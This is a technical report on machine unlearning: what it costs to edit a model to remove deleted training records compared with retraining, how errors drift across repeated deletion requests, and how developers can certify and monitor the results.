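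For personal records, a relearning test needs to check only whether training on some deleted records brings back others. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a deleted medical record already has that record, and learns nothing new if the model repeats it. The test would train the edited model on part of the forget set and question it about the rest, then do the same with a retrained model, which may also get some answers right from what the records have in common.

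## What editing costs against retraining

A single edit usually takes far less computation than retraining. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), retraining an image classifier took 485 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 701 on CIFAR-100, while the edits took roughly 5 to 60 seconds. Other jobs shared the graphics card, so only the rough size of the difference is reliable. These times also exclude preparing for an edit, tuning it and checking the result, any of which can take more computation than retraining.

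### The break-even number of requests

Let C be the cost of retraining once. Editing has a one-time preparation cost F, and each deletion request then adds a cost c for the edit and a cost v for checking it. After N requests,

total cost of retraining = N × C, and

total cost of editing = F + N × (c + v).

Each edit saves C − c − v, so editing becomes cheaper overall once N is larger than F/(C − c − v). If checking costs nothing, the break-even number is

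N = F / (C − c).

Suppose preparation takes as much compute as 1,000 retrainings, which is within the range for datamodel matching, and each edit takes 5% of a retraining. Editing then breaks even at 1,000/0.95, or about 1,053 requests. If checking each edit takes another half a retraining, the break-even point rises to 1,000/0.45, or about 2,222 requests. If each check needs even one freshly retrained model, v is at least C and editing never uses less compute than retraining.

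This assumes that the developer retrains after every request. If the developer waits until there are b requests and retrains once for all of them, the cost per request falls to C/b. The break-even number against edits made one at a time is then F/(C/b − c). With batches of ten, that is 1,000/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20,000 requests. With batches of 20, retraining costs the same per request as an edit, so editing never recovers the cost of preparation.

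The developer could batch the edits too, making one edit per batch of requests. If a larger edit takes no more compute than a small one, the break-even point is 1,053 batches, or 10,530 requests at ten per batch.

### Eight requests on CIFAR-10

Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, measured these costs over eight requests, each to delete 1,000 pictures. Their method, SALA, gives every picture a target. The target for a deleted picture is the range of outputs expected from models that never trained on it, and the target for a retained picture is the range expected from models that did. The preparation cost comes from estimating these targets.

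The full version estimates them by training 64 models on different parts of the data. A shortcut called SMSE gets them from the original training run. For most of that run, it trains two copies of the network, each on half of the data, so every picture is new to one of them. It then merges the copies into the final model.

| Method | Preparation | Average per request | Total for eight requests |
|---|---|---|---|
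| Retraining each time | 0 s | 1,232 s | 9,854 s |
| SALA, full target estimation | 46,212 s | 188 s | 47,715 s |
| SALA with SMSE | 50 s | 51 s | 461 s |

With SMSE, editing took less time than retraining from the first request, and about a twentieth of the time over all eight. With full target estimation, editing still took almost five times as long as retraining after eight requests. At these rates, the total times would be equal at the 45th request, when 45,000 of the 50,000 training pictures would have been removed.

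The 461-second total applies only if the developer trained the original model with SMSE. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the developer would first need an SMSE training run of about 1,240 seconds, and editing would take less total time than retraining from the second request onward. The difference also narrows if the developer waits and retrains once for all eight requests. The eighth retraining, which left out all 8,000 pictures, took 1,580 seconds. That is 3.4 times as long as the eight edits, compared with 21 times for the eight retrainings together.

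The targets that took less computation also gave a worse match. Xiao and colleagues measure how much the output distributions of the edited and retrained models differ on each picture, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. After eight requests, the average was 0.29 with SMSE and 0.15 with full target estimation.

A separate test compared SALA with 12 other methods for deleting a fifth of the pictures. Eleven of these took between 42 and 375 seconds, against 1,626 for retraining. The twelfth, Fisher forgetting, which adds scaled noise to the weights, took longer than retraining, at 2,408 seconds.

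Those times don't include tuning, for which the researchers ran each of the 12 methods about ten times. Ten runs of one method, SalUn, take about 2,200 seconds at 222 seconds each, again more than retraining. The researchers also chose the settings by comparing the results with a retrained model, which a developer who edits to avoid retraining won't have. SALA avoids most of this by trying ten settings for a few steps each and keeping the one that brings the most pictures close to their targets.

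### Typical and unusual records

How much computation an edit takes also depends on which records it removes. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* analyses this for losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. For these losses, retraining and editing by gradient descent approach the same weights at the same rate, so the one that starts closer to those weights finishes sooner.

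In the single-weight model, the nine retained records average 4, so the target weight is 4. Suppose each pass halves the distance to the target and the developer wants to get within 0.01 of it. Retraining from 0 starts 4 away and needs nine passes. If the deleted record is 14, the old weight is 5, so the edit starts 1 away and needs seven passes. If the deleted record is 104, the old weight is 14, so the edit starts 10 away and needs ten passes, one more than retraining.

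A larger training set makes typical records much cheaper to delete. With 10,000 records, deleting the 14 moves the average by only 0.001, so the edit needs no passes at all. In general, the time to delete f of n records is at most proportional to

n × d × ln(1 + (d / (αε)) × (Rf/n)²),

where d is the number of weights, α is the error the developer will accept, ε is the privacy parameter and R is the steepest slope that any record's loss can have. The product n × d is the work of one pass, and the logarithm gives the number of passes.

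This bound requires a finite R. Squared error has no finite R, because its slope keeps growing as a record gets further from the prediction. Even among 10,000 records, one with a value of 100,004 would move the average by 10. The paper proves that a single record can move the best weights any distance, so deleting it by gradient descent can take longer than retraining. A single Newton step would avoid this problem for squared error, but not for most other losses.

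The remedy is to train the original model so that unusual records have little effect on it. At each step, the developer discards the largest and smallest slopes for each weight and averages the rest. In the example, training would discard the outlying record's slope whether it was 14 or 104, so the weight would end up with the same value. The guarantee holds only if at most a third of the records are outliers, and the limit is lower for some losses. In a test on artificial data, editing after ordinary training could take ten times as long as editing after this robust training. However, the developer has to choose robust training before any deletion request arrives, and it may also ignore unusual records that are correct and useful.

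An attacker can exploit this weakness. The paper cites Marchant and colleagues (2022), who planted records designed to slow certified removal and force retraining.

*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* gives another sign that a deletion will be easy. If the edited model still predicts the deleted records well, the old and new weights must be close. By this reasoning, removing the circles in the shapes example would take little compute and removing the star would take much more, so editing saves the most when the deleted records had little influence on the model. *When unlearning is free* (2025) applies this idea to deep networks by doing less work on records that barely influence the model. Combining this approach with the three top-ranked entries from the NeurIPS competition cut running time by up to half.

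The number of deleted records matters too. *When to Forget?* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the ratio of editing time to retraining time for the best possible gradient-based method on the hardest problem, again for losses that curve upwards. Where editing is worthwhile, the upper bound grows with the square of the fraction deleted, so it is a hundred times lower for 1% of the data than for 10%. Editing may not be faster than retraining if the developer wants both very strict privacy and accuracy close to the best achievable. If the requirements are loose enough, adding noise to the old weights is sufficient. The analysis covers only edits that use the retain set, so a method that also uses the forget set might do better.

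### The cost of checking

The strongest measures of the gap need hundreds of retrained models. The most thorough form of the competition's measure uses 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models and repeats the procedure 20 times with new ones, for a total of 40,960 training runs. Reusing the same models for every repeat cuts this to 2,048 and gives the same ranking of methods. For testing individual records, *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) reports that a strong membership attack takes 4.8 GPU hours per record, and offers a version of similar quality that takes 88% less time.

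Triantafillou and colleagues warn that an evaluation more expensive than retraining "defeats the purpose" of an edit. A developer could instead evaluate a method once and rely on that result for later edits, which would make checking part of F and bring v close to zero. They say this would require strong evidence that the method performs equally well on new forget sets and datasets.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether editing methods tuned on one kind of data work on another. Some of the leading entries, tuned on photographs of faces, still beat the older methods when applied to handwritten characters, but others didn't. The entry that resets 99% of the weights in the main layers did best by far without further tuning.

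Results can also change with the forget set, so a good result on one kind may not predict the result on another. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), one method fine-tuned only the last layers of an image classifier. On a random forget set, the edited model's membership score differed from the retrained model's by 11.15 percentage points. On a forget set chosen to be especially hard to forget, the difference was 0.01 points. The retrained model classified every picture in the second set correctly, so an edit that changed almost nothing was already close to it.

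Even with the same data and forget set, the result may depend on the random seed of the original model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 networks for each task and edited each one ten times. If researchers train I original models and edit each one J times, the variance of their average result is

(variance between original models + variance between edits / J) / I.

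Running more edits from one original model reduces only the variance due to editing. For UNSIR, an editing method tested on deleting whole classes, the variance in forget-set accuracy was about 38.6 between original models and 22.9 between edits of the same model. The average over ten edits of one model therefore has a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for one edit of each of ten models.

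Lanyon and colleagues calculated how many original models are needed to estimate forget-set accuracy to within one point. The average was 1 for a method that gives the deleted pictures random labels, 184 for UNSIR and 1,749 for a corrected version of SSD. Training one network takes 17 minutes, so training 184 would take about 51 hours. The developer would then know UNSIR's average performance, but any one model could easily be six points away from it. One evaluation can therefore replace later ones for a stable method such as random labelling, at least on similar data, but not for UNSIR.

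SALA provides some of the better evidence that estimated targets can be reused. It estimated them once for eight removal requests, and the edited model's outputs were no further from a retrained model's after the eighth request than after the first. The test covered only one dataset, with requests of equal size.

A proof would cover every request that meets its assumptions, without requiring retrained models. However, Dolgova and Stich argue that an edit with a worst-case certificate can't be much faster than retraining. They describe this as a tension rather than a strict impossibility, because their argument assumes that training to a slightly less reliable standard takes about as many steps. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) offers a test that also needs no retrained model and looks for statistical signs that the deleted data still influence the edited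 model. The test can reveal a failed removal but doesn't measure the gap to retraining.

Checking a language model also costs money. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), one final evaluation cost about $180 in fees for a second language model to judge the answers. That was too expensive to repeat for every setting, so the researchers tuned their edits with a cheaper measure.

### What it costs to train a large model

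*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that training a usable language model, well short of the most advanced, costs $8 million to $14 million on Nvidia H100 chips. For the most advanced models, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) gives a higher 2026 figure of about $1.5 billion for a single run, but this comes from a scenario, not from any company's accounts.

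Retraining for a single request is hard to justify at any of these prices, but so are the more elaborate editing methods. For a model that costs $10 million to train, an edit at 5% of that would cost $500,000. Preparation worth 1,000 retrainings would cost $10 billion, and a test with 512 retrained models would cost about $5 billion. UNDO, at 60% to 80% of a training run in small models, would save little. For large models, developers need edits that take almost no preparation and can be checked without retraining, but these edits have the least evidence supporting them.

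Companies pretrain a frontier model once per generation, over weeks or months, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). If a developer is going to train a new model anyway, leaving some records out of that run adds little to its cost, since even the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the training compute. An edit is then an extra expense, which the developer pays to remove the data from the current model while the next one is being built.

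### Costs other than compute

Some edits leave the model less accurate than retraining would. When Xiao and colleagues removed a fifth of CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored 93.8% on new pictures. Plain fine-tuning gave 89.0%, gradient ascent 86.0% and SALA 94.4%. A company might well pay for retraining rather than lose about five or eight points of accuracy in a product that many people use.

A developer also has to repeat safety tests whenever the weights change. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, removing refusals changed some models' scores in school mathematics by more than 20 points, so testing only the removed material isn't enough. If every release needs the same tests and requests are handled one at a time, testing costs the same for editing and retraining, so it cancels out of the break-even formula. It doesn't cancel if retraining handles requests in batches, because 1,000 individual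 edits need 1,000 rounds of testing, while retraining in batches of 100 needs ten. On the other hand, the cost of retraining a language model has to include every training stage after pretraining.

Finally, retraining requires storing the full dataset, which *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) calls its main drawback, but most good edits need the dataset too. SALA normally uses the whole training set to decide when to stop. A version that uses only the forget set had a gap of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.14 for the full method. Disk space is cheap, but a licence or a promise to patients may not allow a developer to keep the records after training. A developer who has deleted them can't retrain and has to choose among the edits that work without them.

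## When repeated edits drift from the retrained model

Most experiments delete one set of records from a freshly trained model. In practice, deletion requests keep arriving, and each edit starts from the previously edited model, including its errors. Drift means that the gap between the edited model and a retrained one grows with successive edits. It depends mainly on whether each edit corrects the errors it inherits or only adds more.

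### A bound on the gap

Let e_k be the distance between the edited model and the retrained model after k deletions. Each new deletion also moves the retrained model, by at most d. When the kth edit begins, the model is therefore at most e_{k−1} + d from its new target. If the edit multiplies that distance by ρ and adds a fresh error of at most η, for instance from noise or from stopping early, then

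e_k ≤ ρ(e_{k−1} + d) + η.

Suppose the original model starts with no error, d = 1 and η = 0.1. With ρ = 0.5, the bound is 0.6 after one edit, 0.9 after two and 1.05 after three, and it then approaches 1.2. At that value, the inherited error and the new shift add up to 2.2, the edit halves this to 1.1, and the fresh error brings it back to 1.2. With ρ = 1, every edit adds 1.1, so the bound reaches 33 after 30 edits. With ρ = 1.1, it reaches about 197 after 30 edits.

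If ρ is below 1, the bound settles at (ρd + η)/(1 − ρ) however many requests arrive, so the gap between the edited and retrained models stays limited. If ρ is 1 or more, the bound grows without limit, but the edited model may not drift, since errors in different directions may partly cancel.

### How an edit corrects inherited error

In the earlier model with a single weight, ten records average 5, and deleting the record 14 leaves nine that average 4. Suppose previous edits have left the weight at 5.3 instead of 5. A developer who calculated beforehand that this deletion should change the weight by −1 will move it to 4.3, which is still 0.3 too high.

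A Newton step that uses only the deleted record's slope does slightly worse. At 5.3, that slope is 2 × (5.3 − 14) = −17.4. Dividing it by the curvature of 18 changes the weight by −0.97, to 4.33. If the developer instead measures the slope on the nine retained records, it is 18 × (5.3 − 4) = 23.4. Dividing that by 18 gives 1.3, and subtracting 1.3 from 5.3 gives exactly 4.

These two Newton steps are identical when the old weight is exactly right, so the choice between them hardly matters for a single deletion. Only the step that uses the retained records corrects for error already in the weight. Ordinary gradient descent on those records also corrects for it, but more slowly.

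A developer can still use edits that don't correct inherited error, as long as they keep track of it. In the example, the slope on all the current records is 20 × 0.3 = 6 before the deletion, and 18 × 0.33 ≈ 6 after the step that uses only the deleted record. With squared error this leftover slope never changes, but with other losses each edit adds a little to it. Guo and colleagues keep a running bound on the total and retrain when the bound exceeds the amount their added noise can mask.

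### One, two or three Newton steps

In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how many Newton steps each deletion needs to keep errors from building up. They studied convex models whose number of weights is a fixed fraction of the number of records, and sequences of deletions that may remove any fixed share of the records below 100%. With so many weights, their bound on how far one deletion moves the retrained model doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

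How far repeated edits drift from the retrained model depends on whether the developer keeps a private copy of each model without the noise added for publication. This copy gives the next edit a better starting point, but it may contain traces of deleted records. If the rules forbid keeping this copy, each edit has to start from the noisy published model.

Certifying each release separately doesn't protect against someone who collects all of them. Suppose 300 releases all differ from their retrained models by a small amount in the same direction. Averaging the 300 differences leaves that error unchanged but shrinks the independent noise by a factor of √300, or about 17, which makes the error much easier to detect. To certify the whole sequence, the developer has to add √T times as much noise, where T is the number of deletions.

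Suppose every edited model is within τ of the retrained one before noise is added. Certifying each release at ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 then requires noise with a standard deviation of 10.5τ on every weight, by a formula much like Sekhari and colleagues'. Certifying a sequence of 300 releases requires a standard deviation of about 182τ.

| What the developer keeps | Each release certified | Whole sequence certified |
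|---|---|---|
| A private copy without noise | 1 Newton step | 2 Newton steps |
| Only the published model | 2 Newton steps | 3 Newton steps |

When a model is already close to the retrained weights, a Newton step leaves an error roughly proportional to the square of the starting distance. With n records, and ignoring slowly growing factors, one step from a good private copy brings the model within about 1/√n of the retrained weights, and a second step brings it within about 1/n. For 10,000 records, those distances are about 0.01 and 0.0001.

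Noise can hide an error of 1/√n in a single release without hurting predictions. Hiding the error across a whole sequence of releases would take so much more noise that predictions would suffer, so the error has to be smaller before noise is added, which takes the extra step. Without a private copy, the noise from each release also enters the next edit, and handling it takes one more step.

Shang and colleagues prove that, with their noise levels and tolerances, fewer steps are not always enough. A single step can sometimes be enough, which doesn't contradict the two-step minimum in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* because that minimum was for certificates with δ = 0.

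As a safeguard, the developer also measures the slope of the loss on the retained records after each Newton step. If the slope is still too large after the last permitted step, the developer switches to gradient descent until it is small enough.

### Three hundred deletions in a row

To track the error over many deletions, Shang and colleagues trained logistic regression models with 300 weights on 1,200 artificial records, then deleted 300 of the records one at a time. They kept only the published model between deletions. They repeated the test on 20 datasets for each kind of certificate, with the tolerance τ set to 1/1,200.

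In the runs that certified the whole sequence, the model was on average 3,347τ from the retrained weights when the 300th edit began. Most of that distance was noise from the previous release, because noise of 182τ on each of 300 weights moves a model by about 3,150τ. The first Newton step cut the distance to 139τ, and by the end of the edit it was 0.028τ. In the runs that certified each release separately, the final distance was 0.022τ.

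The safeguard would have kept every edit running until it met the tolerance, so these final distances alone don't rule out accumulating errors. The safeguard was seldom needed, which is better evidence that errors don't accumulate. In a harder test, on data whose loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others, three Newton steps were enough for all but 14 of 3,000 deletions. Gradient descent needed at least 125 times as much arithmetic to do the same.

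The published models carry fresh noise, so their weights are again far from the retrained ones. The researchers measured the effect on datasets of 600 to 4,800 records, deleting a quarter of each and recording the worst loss of predictive quality at any point in the sequence. This loss was close to that of retrained models with the same noise added, so nearly all of it came from the noise rather than the edits. Doubling the dataset cut the worst loss by a factor of about 2.7 with separate certificates and 1.9 with a single certificate for the whole sequence.

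The experiments tested only the settings without a private copy. The theory assumes that the data follow a bell curve and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which rules out deep networks. It also assumes that nobody uses earlier releases to choose what to delete.

### Requests that react to the model

That last assumption often fails. People may ask for deletion because a published model revealed something about them, or because they heard that others had left the dataset. The usual definition of removal treats the list of deletions as fixed and compares the edited model with one retrained on the remaining data. If the list depends on earlier models, the set of remaining records carries information about those models and the data used to train them.

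Even exact retraining can then leak a deleted record. For example, if the earlier model that stores only the largest number in its training set is trained on {3, 7, 9}, the published model stores 9. The person whose number is 7 has decided to leave if the published number is above 8, so they leave. The person whose number is 9 then leaves too, and retraining on the only number left gives a model that stores 3.

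If the third number had been 6, the published figure would have been 7, and the person with the 7 would have stayed. After the 6 was deleted, the retrained model would have stored 7. Anyone who knows about the other two people can therefore learn from the final model whether the deleted number was above 8, even though the developer retrained perfectly every time.

Deletion requests made in response to the model can also undermine the developer's random choices, such as SISA's split of the data. Retraining everything with a new split would fix that, but would not help in the example with the largest number, which involves no randomness.

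*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* uses differential privacy to hide the random choices made in training. If the published models reveal almost nothing about those choices, people cannot tailor their deletion requests to them, and a guarantee proved for requests fixed in advance still holds in a slightly weaker form. A developer has to build in this protection before the first release.

### Whether to count earlier deletions again

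Most work on sequences of deletion requests, including that of Shang and colleagues, compares the model after each request with one retrained without any of the data deleted so far. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) argue that this standard is needlessly strict when people request deletion independently of one another.

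Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara ask for deletion in turn. When Cara leaves, the edited model is usually compared with one trained without any of the three. Benarroch and colleagues would instead compare it with a model trained on everyone except Cara, then edited to remove Ann and then Bob. These two models differ only because of Cara's records, so the noise needed to hide the difference depends on how many records she had, not on how many people left before her.

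They consider the usual reference unfair to people who request deletion late. If a developer relies on differential privacy alone, the guarantee is strongest for the first deletion and weakens as the number of deletions grows, although the hundredth person to leave has done nothing different from the first. With the new reference, every independent request gets the same treatment, and a person's certificate stays valid when others leave later.

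The CoSU method runs a fixed number of noisy gradient steps on the retained data after each request. In its main test, 5 steps multiply an inherited gap by at most about 0.906, and 51 steps by at most about 0.364. With d = 1 and no fresh error, the simple bound would settle at about 9.6 with 5 steps and 0.57 with 51.

The test used 279,306 handwritten digits from 2,480 people and a convex classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network. The researchers deleted all the digits of 100 people, one person at a time, with ε = 0.5 for each request. The edited model's accuracy averaged 81.0% with 5 steps per request and 87.4% with 51. Retraining took 200 steps and gave 88.3% after the last request. A model trained with differential privacy and never edited reached 79.6% at best.

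CoSU's reduction in computation over older methods looks even larger when each request removes a single record. CoSU needed 5 steps to reach about the same accuracy that Descent-to-Delete, the method of Neel and colleagues, reached in about 340. The computation needed for Langevin Unlearning rose with every request and exceeded that of full retraining after the third request. But the other two methods had to match the stricter reference, so part of CoSU's reduction comes from its weaker guarantee.

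Benarroch and colleagues acknowledge that the separate certificates don't combine into a guarantee about everyone who has left. They tested what happens when someone wrongly treats linked requests as independent. One artificial user had 16 copies of a single mislabelled picture, and an attacker who knew all the other data tried to tell whether that user had ever been in the training set. They scored the attack as the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves that would be equally easy to tell apart, and the certificate allowed a score of up to 0.30.

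When one request covered all 16 copies, the attack scored 0.15. It scored 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91 when the researchers spread the copies over two, four and eight requests, each with its own valid certificate. For a real person's digits, the score never exceeded 0.14 however they divided the requests, so the danger may be limited to unusual data. Still, a developer who uses this reference has to recognise which requests belong together, such as those from a family or a company's staff, and merge them or certify them jointly.

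The new reference seems right when unrelated people each want to be treated as if they had never taken part, but it is wrong when a developer discovers poisoned records in stages or a data licence expires in parts. In those cases the aim is a model free of all the affected data, so the right reference is the model retrained without any of it.

The disagreement is about what to certify, and it doesn't mean that CoSU's models drift away. Benarroch and colleagues also bound how much worse each model fits the remaining records than the best possible weights would, and that bound levels off as requests accumulate. They assume that the developer withdraws each old model when a new one comes out, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. A certificate for the whole sequence still holds when old copies remain in circulation, but it guarantees only that the releases together reveal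 no more than a series of noisy retrained models would.

### Deep networks under repeated requests

Deep networks have no comparable theory, and the experiments are short. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) edits an image classifier with adversarial examples, which are pictures changed so slightly that they look the same to a person but make the model give a wrong answer. For each deleted picture, the method finds a very similar adversarial example and trains the model to keep giving the wrong answer for it. Because the two pictures are nearly identical but have different labels, the model becomes less confident about the deleted one, much as a retrained model would be.

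A single edit that removed 10% of CIFAR-10 worked well. With the retained pictures available, a strong membership attack scored 50.2% at telling deleted pictures from new ones, where guessing would score 50%. The edited model's accuracy on new pictures was 93.5%, compared with 94.3% after retraining. Without the retained pictures, the attack scored 52.2% and accuracy was 91.7%.

The researchers then removed the same share of the data in five successive requests of 1,000 pictures each. AMUN still outperformed the other methods they tried, but its edits became less effective as the requests went on, with or without the retained pictures. They used the settings they had chosen for removing 5,000 pictures at once, so better tuning might have slowed the decline.

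When the retained pictures are available, the decline comes from repeatedly training on pictures that will be deleted later. A picture deleted in the fifth request is still in the retain set during the first four, and each of those edits trains the model on it again. The model becomes more confident about the picture, so the fifth edit has more to undo. In terms of the simple bound, further training on the retain set may lower ρ, but too much of it also raises d for every later request.

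When the retained pictures are unavailable, each edit trains the model on only 1,000 deleted pictures and their altered versions, and its accuracy on both retained and new pictures falls with each request. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues advise developers in this position to combine requests into fewer, larger edits, or to use a sample of the retained data if they can get one.

The simple bound shows when batching helps. Suppose nothing corrects inherited error (ρ = 1), and each edit adds far more error (η = 1) than each deletion does (d = 0.1). Thirty separate edits bring the bound to 33, but six edits of five deletions each bring it to only 6 × (0.5 + 1) = 9. If each edit instead halves the gap and adds little error, as in the first example, batches of five raise the level where the bound settles from 1.2 to 5.2, because each edit has a larger shift to correct.

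Recomputing the altered pictures after every request also worked slightly better than preparing them all from the original model. The model's weak spots move as its weights change, so pictures prepared in advance gradually stop matching them. Any edit that depends on quantities stored at the start would presumably have the same problem.

In the eight-request cost study, however, SALA's gap to retraining was no larger at the end than at the beginning. Lu and colleagues used DareU to remove a forget set from a language model in five rounds, and report that the edited model stayed close to the retrained one throughout. DareU penalises changes to the model's answers on retained text, which should limit cumulative damage there. But after a single round, membership scores had indicated that far more of the deleted text remained than the model's answers suggested, so a series of edits that looks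 stable when judged by answers could hide the same problem.

Databases routinely delete rows, and some use neural networks to estimate query answers without reading every row. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2023), in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, tested edits of such networks on tables with 48,000 to 11 million rows. They conclude that editing can work well with smaller or larger batches of deletions, and when new rows are also inserted.

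Databases are an easier case than most. The correct count of deleted rows matching any query is zero, so the developer can test the edited network without retraining. The retained rows are also still in the database, available for further training. In one task, estimating how many rows a query will return, fine-tuning on the retained rows gave more accurate answers than retraining from scratch.

Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied ROME and MEMIT, two methods that change single facts in a language model by altering a few layers. As the edits accumulated, the models slowly lost earlier edits and became worse at other tasks, then collapsed abruptly. Because these methods replace facts rather than remove training records, the study measured damage to the edited models, not their distance from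 a retrained model. The results still suggest that the next edit may do harm even after a long run of edits that seemed harmless.

### When to retrain

A developer whose edits drift can retrain from time to time to bring the gap back to zero. If the largest acceptable gap is E and nothing corrects inherited error, the number of edits that fit between two retrainings is

m = E / (d + η),

rounded down. With E = 11, d = 1 and η = 0.1, that is ten edits. If each edit costs c and retraining costs C, the average cost per request over one cycle is

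(m × c + C) / m = c + C/m.

At 0.05C per edit, ten edits take 0.5C and retraining takes C, so the cycle takes 1.5C, or 0.15C per request. If the retraining also handles an eleventh request, the average falls to about 0.136C.

This total of 0.15C per request is much less than retraining after every request, but more than waiting for ten requests and retraining once, which works out to 0.10C per request. The extra 0.05C gets the data removed sooner, which may matter a great deal to someone whose medical records are in the model, but very little if the deleted data were merely out of date.

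Editing can still take less compute if it makes retraining less frequent. Suppose one pass over the retained data takes 0.05C and multiplies the gap by 0.9, with d = 1, η = 0.1 and E = 5. The bound would settle at 10, but it passes the limit of 5 at the seventh edit, so the developer can make six edits per cycle. This averages 0.05C + C/6, or about 0.217C, per request.

With two passes per edit, ρ falls to 0.81 and the bound settles at about 4.8. Each request then takes 0.10C of computation, less than half as much, and the gap never grows large enough to require retraining. Longer edits can therefore be a better use of computation than frequent retraining when extra passes bring the model closer to the retrained one. AMUN's results give reason to doubt that extra passes always do this in deep networks.

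Counting requests is too crude if some deletions matter more than others. One very unusual record, or one person with thousands of records, may use up as much of the tolerance as ten ordinary requests. If nothing corrects inherited error, the developer should add up d + η for the actual requests and retrain before the total exceeds E.

### What to monitor

For a convex model, the developer can check the gap without retraining. If the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, then

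distance to the retrained weights ≤ (length of the slope on the retained records) / μ.

In the single-weight example, a weight of 4.3 gives a slope of 18 × 0.3 = 5.4, and dividing by the curvature of 18 recovers the error of 0.3. Shang and colleagues use this test to decide when their edits may stop. It requires the retained data and a reliable value for μ, and the developer should apply it before adding noise.

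A deep network has no such formula, so the developer has to watch several weaker signs. Accuracy on new and retained records can reveal general damage. Membership tests should cover records from all earlier requests as well as the latest, because a later edit might restore something an earlier one suppressed. Testing a sample of records that nobody has asked to delete is also useful. If the model's confidence on them is rising, future deletions will probably be harder, as they were with AMUN.

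Just before each scheduled retraining replaces the edited model, the developer can also measure the drift directly by comparing that model with the new one, which was trained on exactly the same retain set. If the gap is well below E, the next cycle can be longer, and if it is above E, the last one was too long. One comparison is weak evidence, because two retrained models also differ from each other, but the evidence gets stronger with every cycle and takes almost no extra work to collect.

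Finally, the developer needs a log of who asked to remove which data, and when. It should show which requests came from the same source and whether any were based on information learned from a released model, since neither Shang and colleagues' certificates nor CoSU's cover requests of that kind. Retraining resets the distance between the models but doesn't undo disclosures from earlier releases.
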